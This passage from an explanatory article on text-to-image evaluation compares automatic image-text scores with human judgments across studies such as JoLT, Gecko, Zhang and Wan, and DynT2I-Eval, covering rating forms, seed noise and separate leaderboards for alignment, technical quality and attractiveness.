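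The trend also held in small tests of finding and outlining objects. For outlining, the score was 75.2 with real training images, 49.3 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 12.6 with Qwen-Image. The study used one low guidance scale (2.0) and no closed generators, so other settings or commercial systems might do better.

### Nine scores for one question

Scores meant to measure the same thing can also disagree. *JoLT* (Koroglu, Jeanneret and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for generating very large, densely detailed images and compares it with three other methods on the same underlying generator. The researchers ran nine image-text scores on 1,600 images and correlated them image by image. The average Spearman correlation between two scores was 0.245. The only strongly correlated pairs were near-duplicates: two versions of DSG (0.88) and two sizes of CLIP (0.61). No pair from different families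 exceeded 0.48. Subtracting each prompt's average, to account for some prompts being harder than others, gave an average correlation of 0.249.

The table shows four of the nine scores for the four methods. For the last row, people chose whether JoLT's picture or the other method's matched the prompt better.

| Measure | JoLT | SEGA | ResDiT | DemoFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 0.463 | 0.509 | 0.566 | 0.588 |
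| VQAScore | 0.628 | 0.718 | 0.892 | 0.840 |
| CLIPScore (larger CLIP) | 27.92 | 30.51 | 29.62 | 31.64 |
| LMM4LMM | 0.367 | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.356 |
| People who preferred JoLT | | 69.0% | 68.3% | 48.5% |

VQAScore ranks ResDiT first and JoLT last, but people preferred JoLT to ResDiT about two times in three. People were evenly split between JoLT and DemoFusion, although DSG and VQAScore both score DemoFusion much higher.

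Eight of the nine scores place JoLT last. The exception is LMM4LMM, a vision-language model trained to rate pictures, which scores JoLT 0.004 below SEGA, a statistically insignificant difference. Koroglu and colleagues attribute the split to details that JoLT adds beyond the prompt. These can crowd the requested objects, which lowers scores that check the objects one by one but not overall ratings.

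That explanation doesn't fit all the evidence, because VQAScore also uses a single question about the whole prompt. One score has almost no correlation with any of the other eight (0.08 at most), and its averages for the four methods lie within 0.015 of one another. Koroglu and colleagues made it their main score because it agreed best with their user study, so the study isn't independent evidence for it.

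Among scores trained on preferences, HPS v2.1 and PickScore ranked DemoFusion first, and ImageReward ranked JoLT first by a small margin. All three shrink each image from 4,096 pixels a side to 224 before scoring it, so each remaining pixel stands for over 300 original ones, and most of the detail that JoLT adds is lost.

### Other prompts and other rating forms

Human raters are the usual way to settle such disputes, but their verdict depends on the form they fill in. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, collected about 108,000 human answers on images from four generators. One set of 1,000 prompts came from existing datasets. The researchers built a second set of the same size, mostly with a language model, to test particular skills such as counting and drawing text. Raters used four forms:

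- a rating from 1 to 5
- a mark for each word of the prompt that the image did or did not show
- yes-or-no questions about parts of the prompt
- a choice between two images side by side

On the prompts from existing datasets, Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat Imagen on the ratings and the word marks but lost to it on the questions and the side-by-side choices. All four differences were statistically significant. The images were the same each time, so the order reversed only because the form of judgment changed. On the skill prompts, Imagen won on all four forms.

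The choice of prompts also changed which generator led. Stable Diffusion XL had the highest average on the existing prompts, and another generator, Muse, had the highest on the skill prompts. However, Wiles and colleagues found no significant difference between the two on three of the four forms when they used the existing prompts. On the skill prompts, Muse was significantly ahead on three forms and tied on the fourth.

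Some of the disagreement comes from prompts that are hard to judge. For "A bottle of Irn-Bru is sitting on a shelf", a rater has to know what a bottle of that Scottish drink looks like. When Wiles and colleagues kept only the prompts on which raters mostly agreed, all the forms gave the same order on the skill prompts. This left 725 skill prompts and 531 others, so the method increases agreement by dropping some difficult cases.

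The ranking of automatic metrics also depended on the task. On the existing prompts, DSG correlated better with the 1-to-5 ratings than PyramidCLIP, a relative of CLIP (Spearman 0.47 vs. 0.27). When choosing between two images, however, PyramidCLIP agreed with people 64.3% of the time and DSG 49.6%, perhaps because DSG's yes-or-no answers often give two images the same score. Plain CLIP was poor at ranking whole generators and sometimes scored the worse one higher.

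### Differences that chance can produce

Every comparison so far used images from one draw of random noise. In *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang and Wan (2025) ask for robustness and significance as well as agreement with people. Robustness means that small, irrelevant changes don't alter the ranking, and significance means that a lead is large enough to be meaningful. Zhang and Wan generated images for 1,000 COCO prompts with four generators, three times with different random seeds.

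| Generator | CLIPScore, three seeds | VQAScore, three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 26.39, 26.34, 26.36 | 91.18, 90.90, 91.06 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 25.93, 25.81, 25.85 | 86.63, 86.01, 85.77 |
| PixArt-Sigma | 25.78, 25.71, 25.75 | 87.04, 87.16, 86.72 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 25.76, 25.58, 25.76 | 76.26, 75.79, 77.32 |

Stable Diffusion 3 ranked first every time. The order stayed the same throughout under VQAScore, but the last two generators swapped places on the third seed under CLIPScore, and the middle two swapped under DSG. These swaps are within noise, since the last two were only 0.01 apart on CLIPScore when they swapped.

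Zhang and Wan conclude that a score whose ranking changes with the seed is less trustworthy. This seems too strict, because if two generators are equally good, even a perfect score will sometimes reverse their order. The better objection to CLIPScore is that it hardly separates generators. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL are within a quarter of a point of each other on CLIPScore but about ten points apart on VQAScore.

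To test robustness on single images, Zhang and Wan added 1 to every pixel value below the maximum of 255, a change nobody can see. CLIPScore moved by 0.74 on average, more than the 0.63 gap between the best and worst generators on the first seed. VQAScore moved by 0.44 on average and 10.4 at worst, and DSG moved by 3.1 on average and 50 at worst. If the shifts go up and down at random, averaging over 1,000 images would reduce CLIPScore's shift to about 0.03, so a generator's average score is much more reliable than the score for one image. The shifts matter more when a program uses the score to pick the best of several candidate images.

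A generator can also have a significantly higher average score without scoring higher on most prompts. On one seed, PixArt's average VQAScore was significantly higher than Stable Diffusion XL's (87.16 against 86.01), yet PixArt scored higher on 49% of the prompts and Stable Diffusion XL on 50%. The difference in averages probably comes from a few prompts on which one generator failed badly, since Kasaei and colleagues found that VQAScore gives most images values close to the maximum. Even Stable Diffusion 3, which led Stable Diffusion XL by 4.5 points on average, scored higher on only 60% of prompts.

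Which settings score best can depend on the prompts. In *DynT2I-Eval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 26 combinations of settings for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 500 prompts and took the one with the best VQAScore. On three more sets of 500, sampled in the same way, that combination came 23rd, 21st and 22nd, and kept at most 14% of its gain over the default settings. The researchers take this as a reason to keep replacing the prompts, so that developers can't tune a model to a known test. Part of the original gain was probably luck, which new prompts also expose.

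### Three leaderboards for the same generators

*DynT2I-Eval* compares generators in pairs on new prompts and updates their ratings after every round, as in chess. It keeps three leaderboards. For alignment, a vision-language model checks two images against the prompt and a list of the prompt's requirements, and is told to ignore beauty. A second model judges technical quality, such as sharpness, and a third judges attractiveness. The table gives the ranks of six of the 12 generators.

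| Generator | Alignment | Technical quality | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| LongCat-Image | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| FLUX.1-Krea-dev | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 12 | 5 | 2 |

Across all 12 generators, the Spearman correlation is 0.26 between alignment and technical quality, −0.10 between alignment and attractiveness, and −0.01 between technical quality and attractiveness. With so few generators, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero.

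Z-Image-Turbo is rated 1,232 on alignment and 446 on attractiveness, while Stable Diffusion XL is rated 247 and 1,518. This reversal is far larger than the uncertainty, as the standard errors run from about 33 to 98. Other places on the leaderboards are effectively tied. On alignment, FLUX.1-Krea-dev ranks fourth at 1,239 and Z-Image-Turbo fifth at 1,232, with standard errors of about 35. Some comparisons come out the same on all three leaderboards, including LongCat-Image's lead over seven of the other 11 generators.

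The standard errors reflect only random variation in the comparisons, so they would not reveal an error that the judge makes consistently. In a check of 150 pairs for each leaderboard, the automatic verdict exactly matched a human one 85% of the time on alignment, 81% on technical quality and 76% on attractiveness. Most disagreements were about whether to call a pair a tie. Wang and colleagues advise particular caution with the attractiveness ranking, because taste is subjective and the judge's preferences come from its training data.

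### Matching the reference to the question

An evaluator has to decide what they want to learn from the images before choosing a score. The right baseline then shows how much of the score comes from factors they didn't mean to measure, as ImageNet's validation photographs did for FID.

| Question | Reference | Baseline to report beside it | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it follow the prompt? | The prompt, turned into one or more questions for a named vision-language model | The same generator at several guidance scales and random seeds | A higher score for stronger guidance when the picture is no more correct |
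| Is it this thing? | Photographs of the thing that the generator did not receive, or written facts about it | Other real photographs of the thing, and photographs of a close lookalike | A low score for a correct picture in a new pose or style |
| Does it look like the real distribution? | A large set of photographs from the setting where people will use the images | A second set of real photographs from the same source | A perfect score for images that belong to the wrong prompts, and a penalty for anything rare in the chosen set |
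| Is it a copy? | The photographs that the generator did receive | The similarity between separate real photographs of the same thing, and the score of an untouched copy | A false alarm when the task calls for an exact likeness, and a miss when the generator pastes the subject onto a new background |
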